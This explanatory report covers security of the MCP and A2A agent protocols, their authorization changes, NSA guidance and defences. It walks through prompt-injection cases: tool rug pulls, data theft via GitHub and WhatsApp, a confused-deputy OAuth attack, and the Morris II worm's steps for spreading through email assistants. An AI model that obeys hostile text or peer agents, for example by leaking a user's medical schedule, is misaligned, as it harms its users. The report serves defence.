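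HTTPS protects a connection but doesn't show that whoever is at the other end is trustworthy, so a fraudulent shop can have a valid certificate. The GitHub attack that Invariant Labs demonstrated would have worked just as well over a secure connection, because the hostile text came from GitHub's own server.

Palo Alto Networks' *Safeguarding AI Agents* overlooks this limit when it compares A2A with HTTPS. It calls A2A "robust and secure by design" and tells customers that the remaining risk depends heavily on how developers implement and manage clients and servers. That advice is reasonable for impostors and stolen logins, but the travel assistant and the airline's agent could both implement A2A flawlessly and still pass on a stranger's instruction.

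Forrester warned security chiefs that adding authentication to A2A has drawbacks, comparing it to encrypting the traffic between microservices, the small programs that make up a larger application. Companies gain confidentiality and trust, but messages take longer and someone has to manage the certificates. Some companies will probably leave these checks out where nobody requires them.

### Email

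The Social Science Research Council's *Agents Need a Public Square* (2026) argues that A2A closely resembles email. Both carry messages between parties without a central operator, and both rely on web domains for trust. People tend to believe an email from `irs.gov`, and they would probably believe an agent at `airbnb.com` for the same reason.

The essay argues for a public space where agents can broadcast requests. Like email, which doesn't help anyone find a stranger's address, A2A does little to help an assistant find an agent it has never heard of. If the comparison holds, A2A will struggle to spread beyond groups of agents that already know one another. The evidence so far fits, since what appeared to be the largest A2A registry in June 2026 had just 100 publicly accessible agents.

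Email's security history resembles the web's. SMTP, the protocol that carries messages between email services, dates from 1981 and doesn't establish whether a message can be trusted. Separate standards called SPF, DKIM and DMARC now help by checking the sender's domain. A2A starts from a better position because an Agent Card can list login requirements.

Checking the sender's domain can expose a forgery, but it doesn't stop a genuine sender from sending a dishonest message. Email recipients have usually been people, who can ignore an odd request, whereas an agent may carry it out within seconds. The Social Science Research Council acknowledges that a public square for agents would be a large target for prompt injection.

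### Packages and plug-ins

Invariant Labs compared rug pulls with malicious changes to packages on the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public library of Python code, and borrowed a remedy from package security. A client can "pin" a tool by storing a checksum, a short value computed from the tool's description. If the server later changes the description, the checksum no longer matches and the client can refuse to load the tool.

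This is one of the more useful comparisons because it suggests a specific fix, which is pinning. Pinning the description would expose the kind of rug pull Invariant demonstrated. Pinning the package would have protected anyone who stayed on an earlier, harmless version of `postmark-mcp`. The comparison is weaker for remote servers because their operators can change the code behind an unchanged description, and the user has no copy to check.

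Other commentators compared MCP servers with plug-ins and other add-ons. In *MCP: Untrusted Servers and Confused Clients, Plus a Sneaky Exploit*, Johann Rehberger wrote that the way clients discover tools reminded him of COM and ActiveX. COM is a Microsoft system that lets one program find and use parts of another, and ActiveX brought such parts to web pages. Rehberger called COM and its networked version "a security nightmare", but of MCP's future he said only "let's see how MCP will go".

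Den Delimarsky, who was helping to improve MCP's authorization rules, was more definite in *Old Security Rakes In New MCP Yards*. He described a server as "effectively a 'plug-in'" and wanted users to treat a local one like any unknown program from the internet. Such a program can read files directly, so it doesn't need prompt injection to steal them. He expected people to repeat the mistakes of 2001 and click through warnings as they do on Windows. Many MCP users chose "Always Allow", which suggests he was right about the warnings.

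windshock's *MCP is repeating RPC security history* (2026), a pseudonymous blog post, extends the comparison to browser extensions and to older systems that let one computer run functions on another. It argues that the real danger in MCP is not prompt injection but settings that silently turn into permission to run code. This closely matches what OX Security found in applications that let strangers edit their MCP settings. But the post is wrong to rule out prompt injection as the real danger. In the GitHub attack, nobody changed any settings or ran any of the attacker's code.

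The plug-in comparison is useful for understanding malicious programs. But developers would be wrong to conclude from it that isolating the program is enough, as they might with a browser extension, because a sandbox would not have stopped the WhatsApp attack.

### Company networks that trusted everyone inside

Many companies used to treat their internal network as safe and concentrate on keeping attackers out. Hood writes in *Zero Trust Was Designed for Humans, not Agents* that a 2009 breach of Google discredited this assumption. Google responded with BeyondCorp, a design that treats even the internal network as hostile and verifies every request. Security specialists call this zero trust.

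AWS applies the same lesson to agents. Its guidance lists common mistakes, including trusting all internal agents by default and letting any agent contact any other regardless of how much each should be trusted. HALOCK, a security consultancy, compares communication between agents with service-oriented architecture, which builds software from separate services that call one another. HALOCK too recommends zero trust, and tells developers to assume that the model is confused or compromised.

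This comparison is the best fit for instructions passed between agents. An agent that obeys another agent without question resembles an old company server that accepted any request from inside the building. If the comparison holds, an attacker who controls one agent will soon reach others, and companies will have to divide their agents into groups with separate permissions. Microsoft's "onboarding buddy" attack is consistent with the first prediction, since the second agent gave its owner's medical schedule to a friendly peer.

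Zero trust checks who is making a request and whether that party is allowed to make it, but an assistant misled by a stranger's email passes both checks. Dividing agents into groups still limits the damage, because the assistant can misuse only the permissions its group has.

### The Morris worm and its successors

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's rogue agents are a normal accident*, he only wanted to measure the size of the network, but a bug made the program overwhelm the machines it reached. It reached about 6,000 of 60,000 networked devices, according to IT Brew's *AI worms demonstrate new kind of cyberattack* (2024).

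The foundation tells this story in an essay about OpenAI's agents, which had also caused harm their developers did not intend. Before MCP existed, the law professor Jonathan Zittrain brought up the worm on a Lawfare podcast while explaining why he wanted governments to regulate agents. Both use the worm as an example of a program whose maker lost control of it. The warning is fair, but one accident in 1988 can't show how likely a similar one is among agents.

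A group of researchers tested a closer parallel. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, built Morris II, named after the original, eight months before Anthropic released MCP. It spreads between email assistants as follows:

1. The attacker sends an email containing a prompt that instructs a model to repeat the prompt in its output and to do something harmful, such as revealing personal data.
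2. The recipient's assistant stores the email automatically.
3. When the assistant later drafts a message, it retrieves the stored email as background and the model follows the prompt.
4. The new message carries the prompt, and any private data, to the next assistant.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that an updated version of the study used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of Enron, a defunct energy company. In one set-up, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant. At that rate, an outbreak would grow if each compromised assistant sent more than five messages to equally vulnerable ones. The attack also requires software that automatically stores and retrieves emails from strangers. The study shows that such a worm is feasible but does not show that one has spread through public email.

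Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a worm at the University of Toronto that uses a language model to find weaknesses in each computer it reaches and runs that model on the machines it has taken over. In 15 one-week trials on an isolated network of 33 machines, it broke into an average of 23.1 and copied itself to an average of 20.4. (The paper gives the first figure as 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 of 33 is 70%.) The worm also read published security advisories and used them to exploit three flaws made public after the model's training ended.

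Gary McGraw, who runs a non-profit that studies AI security, said in *A new AI-powered computer worm* (Goldman, 2026) that the Toronto worm should be a wake-up call like the Morris worm. Jamieson O'Reilly, who tests companies' defences, was more cautious, noting that the researchers had deliberately made their targets vulnerable and that real companies have monitoring and other barriers. Copying a large model between machines also creates unusual traffic that defenders might notice. The Toronto worm attacks ordinary computers and needs neither MCP nor A2A, so it is better evidence about what AI attackers can do than about weaknesses in the protocols.

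The comparison with the Morris worm helps show how quickly an attack can spread when many machines share a weakness, but it is misleading about how to stop such an attack. Guan and colleagues explain that earlier worms carried a fixed set of attacks, so fixing the flaws they exploited stopped them. The Toronto worm can look for another flaw, and Morris II depends on a model following hostile text, which no patch completely prevents. Even a complete patch helps only those who install it. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw behind the 2017 WannaCry worm months before the worm struck.

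### The flash crash

SIPRI used the 2010 flash crash as an example of harm without an attacker, urging governments to act before agents are in wide use because adding safeguards later "is often costly and cumbersome". The web's history partly supports this, since encryption did become common, but only about 25 years after HTTPS was introduced. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, published on Schneier on Security, also uses the crash to describe a possible cascade among millions of agents, each doing exactly what it is meant to do.

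Trading programs and AI agents can both react to one another faster than people can intervene. If the comparison holds, agents could cause sudden losses that no test of a single agent would reveal. This is plausible, since researchers have already seen feedback loops and floods of requests among agents. But the trading programs' role in the crash is disputed. The crash also took place on exchanges with common rules and operators that can halt trading. Agents that deal with one another through A2A have no such operator, so a cascade among them could be harder to stop.

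### Database injection and the telephone network

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre wrote a 2025 article to warn security professionals against relying on the resemblance between prompt injection and SQL injection. This comparison is the most tempting because the two attacks look so similar.

Security researchers first described SQL injection in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010. By then many websites relied on databases, but few were protected against the attack. After a decade of break-ins and leaks, developers adopted better defaults, and David C writes that the flaw is now rare in websites. Padilla still found database injection in live MCP servers in July 2026.

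The cure worked because programmers could send a command and a visitor's text to the database separately. The telephone network later made a similar separation. The security writer Bruce Schneier recounts in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) that in the 1960s, anyone who played a 2,600-hertz tone into an AT&T pay phone could call for free, because the network carried its control signals on the same channel as people's voices. A plastic whistle from a box of breakfast cereal produced the right note.

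AT&T could change the tones or try to keep them secret, but callers could attack the new ones in the same way. The problem ended only when a new standard, Signaling System 7, moved the control signals to a separate channel in the 1980s. CERT.at (2025), Austria's computer emergency response team, also uses the telephone network to explain prompt injection.

The telephone comparison explains the problem well, and Schneier explains why the solution doesn't carry over. A language model processes instructions and data as one text, and much of its usefulness comes from letting the data change what it does. If the airline emails the user that her flight now leaves two hours earlier, the travel assistant should move her taxi booking. An assistant that never let an email influence its actions would be safe from hostile emails but couldn't do this. A database doesn't have this conflict because it never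 needs to treat a visitor's name as a command.

SQL injection is therefore misleading about how prompt injection will end, though it may show what will happen first. Websites suffered years of attacks even though a reliable remedy existed. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build language models into most of their software, this time without an equivalent remedy. Schneier expects defences to remain piecemeal for now, but he thinks a researcher will someday work out how to separate the two channels.

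## What protocol changes and other safeguards can fix

Since March 2025, MCP's maintainers have revised its rules for logins and permissions four times, and A2A's maintainers have added a way to sign Agent Cards. These changes mostly help software establish who is making a request. They do much less to protect agents from hostile text, so that protection still depends on the people who build and run them.

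### How MCP's authorization rules developed

The March 2025 revision based authorization for remote servers on OAuth 2.1, which lets a user give a program access to an account without giving it her password. If the travel assistant wants to use a remote calendar server, it works like this:

1. The assistant opens the calendar's login page in the user's browser.
2. She logs in and sees what the assistant wants, such as permission to read her calendar but not to change it.
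3. If she agrees, the login service sends the assistant a one-time code.
4. The assistant exchanges the code for an access token and sends the token with every request to the calendar server.

An attacker who intercepted the code could try to exchange it before the assistant does. The revision therefore required PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange), in which the assistant generates a random secret and at first sends only a value computed from it. The assistant must send the secret itself in step 4, so an attacker can't use the code alone. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* that PKCE matters because MCP clients often run on users' own computers, where they can't keep a permanent password hidden.

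In June 2025, the maintainers began requiring clients to name the server they want a token for, and servers to reject tokens meant for anyone else. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains a related ban on token passthrough, in which an MCP server accepts a token meant for another service and forwards it there. If the travel company's server forwarded a token for the user's airline account to the airline, the airline's records might not show that the travel company had made the request, and a thief with a stolen airline token could use the travel company's server to extract data.

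The same page describes a confused-deputy attack on servers that connect a client to another service. The travel company's server might use one fixed ID with the airline for every client. Once the user agrees, her browser keeps a cookie recording her consent to that ID. An attacker can then register his own client with the travel company's server and send her a link. If she clicks it, the airline finds the cookie and skips its consent page, and the attacker receives a code that gives him access to her account.

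To prevent this, the travel company's server must ask her to approve each client by name before contacting the airline. This works because the server can distinguish one registered client from another. A language model can't reliably identify whose text led to a tool call, so the confused-deputy problem inside the model remains.

Clients often connect to servers their developers don't know, so the early rules recommended letting clients register themselves automatically with each login service. Since November 2025, the project has preferred that a client's developer publish a file on the web and use its address to identify the client. The July 2026 version deprecated automatic registration. It also requires clients to check which login service sent a code, if the response names the service. Otherwise, an attacker could trick a client that uses several login services into sending one service's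 code to another.

TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* points out that MCP's authorization rules are optional for developers. A remote server can therefore still have no login.

### The stateless version of July 2026

The version of MCP released on 28 July 2026 is the largest revision since the protocol's launch, according to Model Context Protocol (2026). Previously, a remote server could give each client a session ID, and anyone who stole it might be able to take over the session. The new version has no sessions, and each request carries the information the server needs to process it, so a company can spread requests over many machines.

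Some of the other changes also help with security. A server may now question the user only while it is handling a request from her client, so every question can be traced to something she or her agent started. Requests to remote servers name the tool in a header, which network equipment can read without opening the message, so an employer could block a tool that deletes files. The specification also standardizes the labels that let developers follow a call from the host to the server and on to other systems, as long as each one keeps them.

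A server that needs to remember something between calls now creates a handle, such as a trip number, and the model includes it in later calls. If the travel company numbered its trips in order and didn't check who owned them, a stranger could guess the user's trip number and change her booking. Akamai, a security company, warns about this kind of takeover. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, adds that a hostile prompt could make an agent reveal a handle.

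A stolen handle is useful only if the server doesn't check who is using it, and MCP's security guidance says that servers MUST NOT treat a handle as proof of identity. The headline of Kale's article therefore applies more to a badly built server than to the new specification. But the guidance only recommends tying each handle to a user, which a server without a login can't do.

SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* (2026) reports further concerns from Akamai. Developers might accidentally copy passwords into the new headers, where every system along the way could record them. An attacker could also start a long, resource-intensive task and disconnect, leaving the server to do the work.

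The July version also deprecated sampling, which lets a server request output from the user's model. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging* mainly cites low adoption and complexity, since clients had to handle human approval and model selection. It treats security as an added benefit, because sampling gave servers another route for prompt injection and data theft. The specification has to keep the feature for at least twelve months, so the risk will not disappear before July 2027. Servers that connect directly to a model provider will no longer use the user's model, but the user will also lose the chance to review what those servers send.

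None of these changes prevents a rug pull. The July 2026 changes to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) do not require hosts to show users a tool description that has changed. Each list of tools now comes with a time limit, which sets how long the client can treat the list as fresh but does not establish whether the next one can be trusted. *Compatibility at a Cost* (2026) found that MCP's Python software development kit omitted the rule on notices of changed tools, so a client could load a new description without any alert. The study attributes this to MCP's many optional rules, which help different kinds of software work with the protocol but leave gaps in enforcement.

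### What a signed Agent Card proves

A2A's specification provided for logins from the start, so its security changes have been smaller. Version 0.3, released in July 2025, let an agent's operator sign its Agent Card. The operator puts the card into a standard form and uses a private key to compute a signature from it. A client checks the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has changed the card's contents. Version 1.0 moved away from two older OAuth methods, including one in which users give the client their password, and let a card require PKCE.

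Signing would let the travel assistant detect that a catalogue had altered the airline's card to send bookings to a different address. It would not expose the "Global Flight Desk", because its operator can sign its own false claims and hidden instructions with its own key. The travel assistant also needs another way to find out which key belongs to the airline, or an impostor could copy the card and sign it with a different key.

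### The National Security Agency's guidance

NSA (2026) announced the US National Security Agency's guidance on MCP on 20 May 2026. It is for organizations that use the protocol for sensitive or important work, such as searching medical records. The National Security Agency considers MCP promising but argues that its "rapid proliferation has outpaced the development of its security model". The guidance has eight categories of concern:

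| Concern | The agency's criticism |
|---|---|
| Access control | Many systems have no login, and those that do often fail to separate permission to read from permission to change or delete |
| Data formats | Messages can contain code or prompts, and MCP leaves it to developers to check them |
| Approval | A server that the user already trusts can often gain new abilities without asking her again |
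| Tokens and sessions | MCP does not require developers to make tokens expire or to replace them regularly |
| Poor set-up | A developer may build an unprotected weather server and later use it for personal data |
| Inconsistent behaviour | Two agents may interpret the same request differently, and an attacker can exploit this |
| Logs | Many systems record little or nothing about what they did |
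| Overload | Floods of requests or needlessly complex tasks can exhaust a server |

The agency makes nine recommendations. It advises organizations to choose maintained projects, because developers have abandoned many popular servers. Organizations should also keep tools that handle public data apart from tools that handle sensitive data, check the inputs of every call, and run tools in sandboxes with as little access as possible. The agency also recommends adding signatures and expiry times to messages, which would stop an attacker from altering a message or resending an old one. MCP relies on encrypted connections instead of signing individual messages, but the protocol cannot enforce or verify the encryption.

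Another recommendation is to treat every tool's output as untrusted input to the next step, even if the organization has vetted the tool. The remaining three are to log every call with its exact inputs and the identities involved, to keep an inventory of MCP software and patch it, and to scan the organization's network for unauthorized servers.

The claim that adoption outpaced security is well supported for MCP's early months, since the protocol had no authorization rules until the month OpenAI adopted it. But the agency gives no adoption figures, and its examples come from other people's research, including Invariant Labs' attacks and the MCP Inspector flaw. Its criticism that MCP did not tie sessions to users' identities was out of date two months later, when MCP no longer had sessions. Its complaint about tokens still applies, because the July list of changes sets no maximum token lifetime.

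The agency also argues that established defences do not adequately address the new risks, and that organizations can't patch them one by one. Yet most of its recommendations are established defences, such as sandboxes, logs and patches. These can reduce the damage from hostile text, but the agency doesn't say how software could reliably recognise such text in a tool's output.

Dhamsania (2026) writes in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* that the agency and Microsoft both concluded that companies should put a central layer in front of all their servers. This overstates the agency's confidence. The agency suggests ordinary proxies and firewalls for some tasks but warns that proxies designed to inspect MCP messages are still immature.

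### Safeguards that companies and developers can add

Pinning a tool's description lets a client refuse a version the user hasn't approved. A company can do this once for all its staff by keeping a registry of approved tools and checking for changes. According to Dhamsania, Microsoft advises its cloud customers to do this. Stanley's *MCP security isn’t inevitable* describes Microsoft's plans for a similar registry in Windows. To be listed, a server would need signed code, a security test and a declaration of the privileges it requires, and it couldn't silently change its tool definitions.

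Narrow permissions limit what a misled agent can do. Microsoft warns against giving an agent full access to a mailbox when it only needs to read messages. A travel assistant that can read email but not send it could not forward a passport scan by email, though it might still leak the scan through another tool. Short-lived tokens limit how long a thief can use a stolen one.

Separating data flows means keeping text from strangers away from private data and from tools that can send that data out. Splitting this work between agents helps only if one does not simply obey the other. An employer can also block connections to unapproved addresses, as the National Security Agency recommends. This would have stopped many of the leaks in earlier demonstrations, but not the one through GitHub, where the stolen data went to a site the user had already approved.

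A stricter design has one model plan all the steps from the user's request alone. A second model, with no access to tools, then reads the outside text and returns only the details the plan needs, such as a date. A hostile email could still supply a false date but couldn't add a step. However, the assistant also couldn't respond to a genuine email by doing something the user hadn't asked for, such as moving her taxi after a flight change.

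An approval window is useful only if it shows what is about to happen. MCP's security guidance now requires clients that install local servers with one click to show the exact command in full, identify it as potentially dangerous and let the user cancel. The same standard for tool calls would have revealed the stolen text that Cursor hid in the WhatsApp demonstration. Users who see too many requests are likely to stop reading them, so developers may do better to reserve full windows for payments, deletions and messages to new recipients.

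Logs help people find out how an attack happened, though they don't prevent it. An investigator tracing an attack like Microsoft's "onboarding buddy" test would need the go-between's messages as well as the victim's.

| Safeguard | Weakness it addresses | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth login | Strangers using an open server | A misled assistant with a valid token |
| Tokens limited to one server | Reuse of a token at another service | Misuse at the right service |
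| Consent for each client | An attacker's client using consent the user gave to another | A user who approves the wrong client |
| End of sampling | Servers sending prompts to the user's model | Hostile text in descriptions and results |
| Signed Agent Card | A card that someone has altered | False or hostile text the operator wrote |
| Pinned description or package | Rug pulls and malicious updates | Poison in the first version, or changed code on a remote server |
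| Sandbox | Malicious or faulty local software | Hostile text that reaches the model |
| Narrow permissions | Excessive access | Harm within the permissions granted |
| Separate data flows | Theft of private data | Harmful actions that need no private data |
| Approval window | Calls the user did not want | Users who approve without reading |
| Logs | Attacks that nobody can trace | The harm itself, and records that partners don't share |

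The hardest case is a correctly authenticated agent that passes on a harmful instruction. For example, an assistant might read a stranger's email asking to cancel the user's flight and pass the request to the airline's agent. The assistant's token is valid and limited to the airline, the signature on the airline's Agent Card is genuine, no tool description has changed, and no private data leaves the user's accounts. Checks on these would therefore not stop the cancellation, and the logs would record it as routine.

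Two of the safeguards could still help. The user could give the assistant a token that lets it book but not cancel, if the airline offers one. Or the airline could ask her to confirm the cancellation in its own app, where the assistant can't confirm it for her. Both work only if someone has decided in advance that cancelling is risky. Neither would help with an instruction that looks like the assistant's normal work, such as booking a more expensive hotel within her budget.

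### How many servers follow the newer rules

Zhou and colleagues found 7,973 live remote MCP servers on the internet. Of these, 40.55% offered their tools without a login, 29% used fixed keys and 30.45% used OAuth. Most of the open servers that the researchers sampled appeared to be tests or demonstrations, but one gave anyone access to more than 5,000 customer records, including names, phone numbers and addresses.

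The researchers tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in how each implemented it, for a total of 325. Some of the flaws could let an attacker take over a user's account. Flaws in automatic registration affected 96.6% of the servers, which supports the maintainers' decision to deprecate it. But the researchers chose only servers that offered automatic registration and had to leave out many that companies had restricted, so the results probably don't represent all OAuth servers.

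An earlier study, Astrix's *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, found OAuth in only 8.5% of more than 5,000 open-source servers, while 53% relied on fixed keys. The higher figure from Zhou and colleagues, 30.45%, may partly reflect progress, but they studied servers that were online, while Astrix studied published code.

Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* found that of 12,520 services online in April 2026, 89.4% reported the March 2025 version of the protocol, 1% the June 2025 version and 0.7% the November 2025 version. These figures may understate how many servers had updated, because MCP requires a server to reply with the version a client requests if it supports that version. Censys wrongly believed that March 2025 was the latest version, so if its scanner requested that one, many newer servers would have reported it too.

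None of these counts covers the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol. Four of the protocol's development kits supported that version on the day of its release, which makes updating easier but doesn't show how many developers have updated.

### Who should enforce security

The maintainers leave much of the enforcement to the people who build and run MCP software. According to the Model Context Protocol security policy, the development kit can't protect users from a malicious local server, because a server can already run any code once the user starts it. Anyone who wants to run a local server with fewer privileges has to isolate it with other software. The maintainers accept responsibility for flaws in the specification and the official kits. When someone reports a flaw in one kit, its maintainers check the others for it and try to release the fixes together.

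Critics say this shifts the burden to people who are less able to handle it, which OX Security calls "Fault-Diversion". According to flyingpenguin, Anthropic declined all four changes that OX proposed. OX wanted a list of permitted commands, an explicit setting for dangerous ones, local servers that start only from a declared manifest instead of any command, and marketplaces that verify developers' identities. Akamai and Kale make a related complaint that the July 2026 version leaves more security decisions to developers.

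The MCP specification has some normative security requirements, meaning rules that developers must follow. For example, Model Context Protocol's *Security Considerations* says that servers MUST check that each token is meant for them. Mohiuddin's draft on MCP's security goes too far in saying that the specification has no such requirements.

MCP's maintainers could require hosts to show users a changed tool description before using it. They are right that a specification can't force anyone to comply, but that is also true of the rules on tokens, which they made mandatory. Some developers would still ignore the new rule, but it would make clear who is at fault, and customers could ask whether a product complies. The project already has a test suite for its official software development kits, and since July 2026 a change to the standard can't become final until the suite includes a matching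 test.

Hosting companies may be better placed to secure MCP servers than the protocol's maintainers or individual developers. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) found that 35% of servers hosted outside Smithery were open, compared with none of those hosted by Smithery, which requires a login for all of them. The study examined only seven open servers in detail. If it found no others, the 35% comes from about 20 servers and is a rough estimate. The Smithery result is more informative because a single default setting protected every server, regardless of its developer's skill.

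Large vendors are adding their own protections. Google Cloud's MCP servers have detailed permissions, logs and a filter for prompt injection, and GitHub lets companies turn MCP off for their staff. A company that uses several vendors has to find out what each one provides, since the protocol doesn't guarantee any of it.

### Official work on standards

The National Security Agency's document is advice, not a standard. For agents in general, it refers readers to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which Australia's cyber security agency published in 2026. It also cites the work of CoSAI, an industry project within the standards organization OASIS. CoSAI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), which its board approved in January, is also advice.

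Mohiuddin has submitted his draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, including those for OAuth. Anyone can submit a draft, and it has no official standing unless the organization adopts it.
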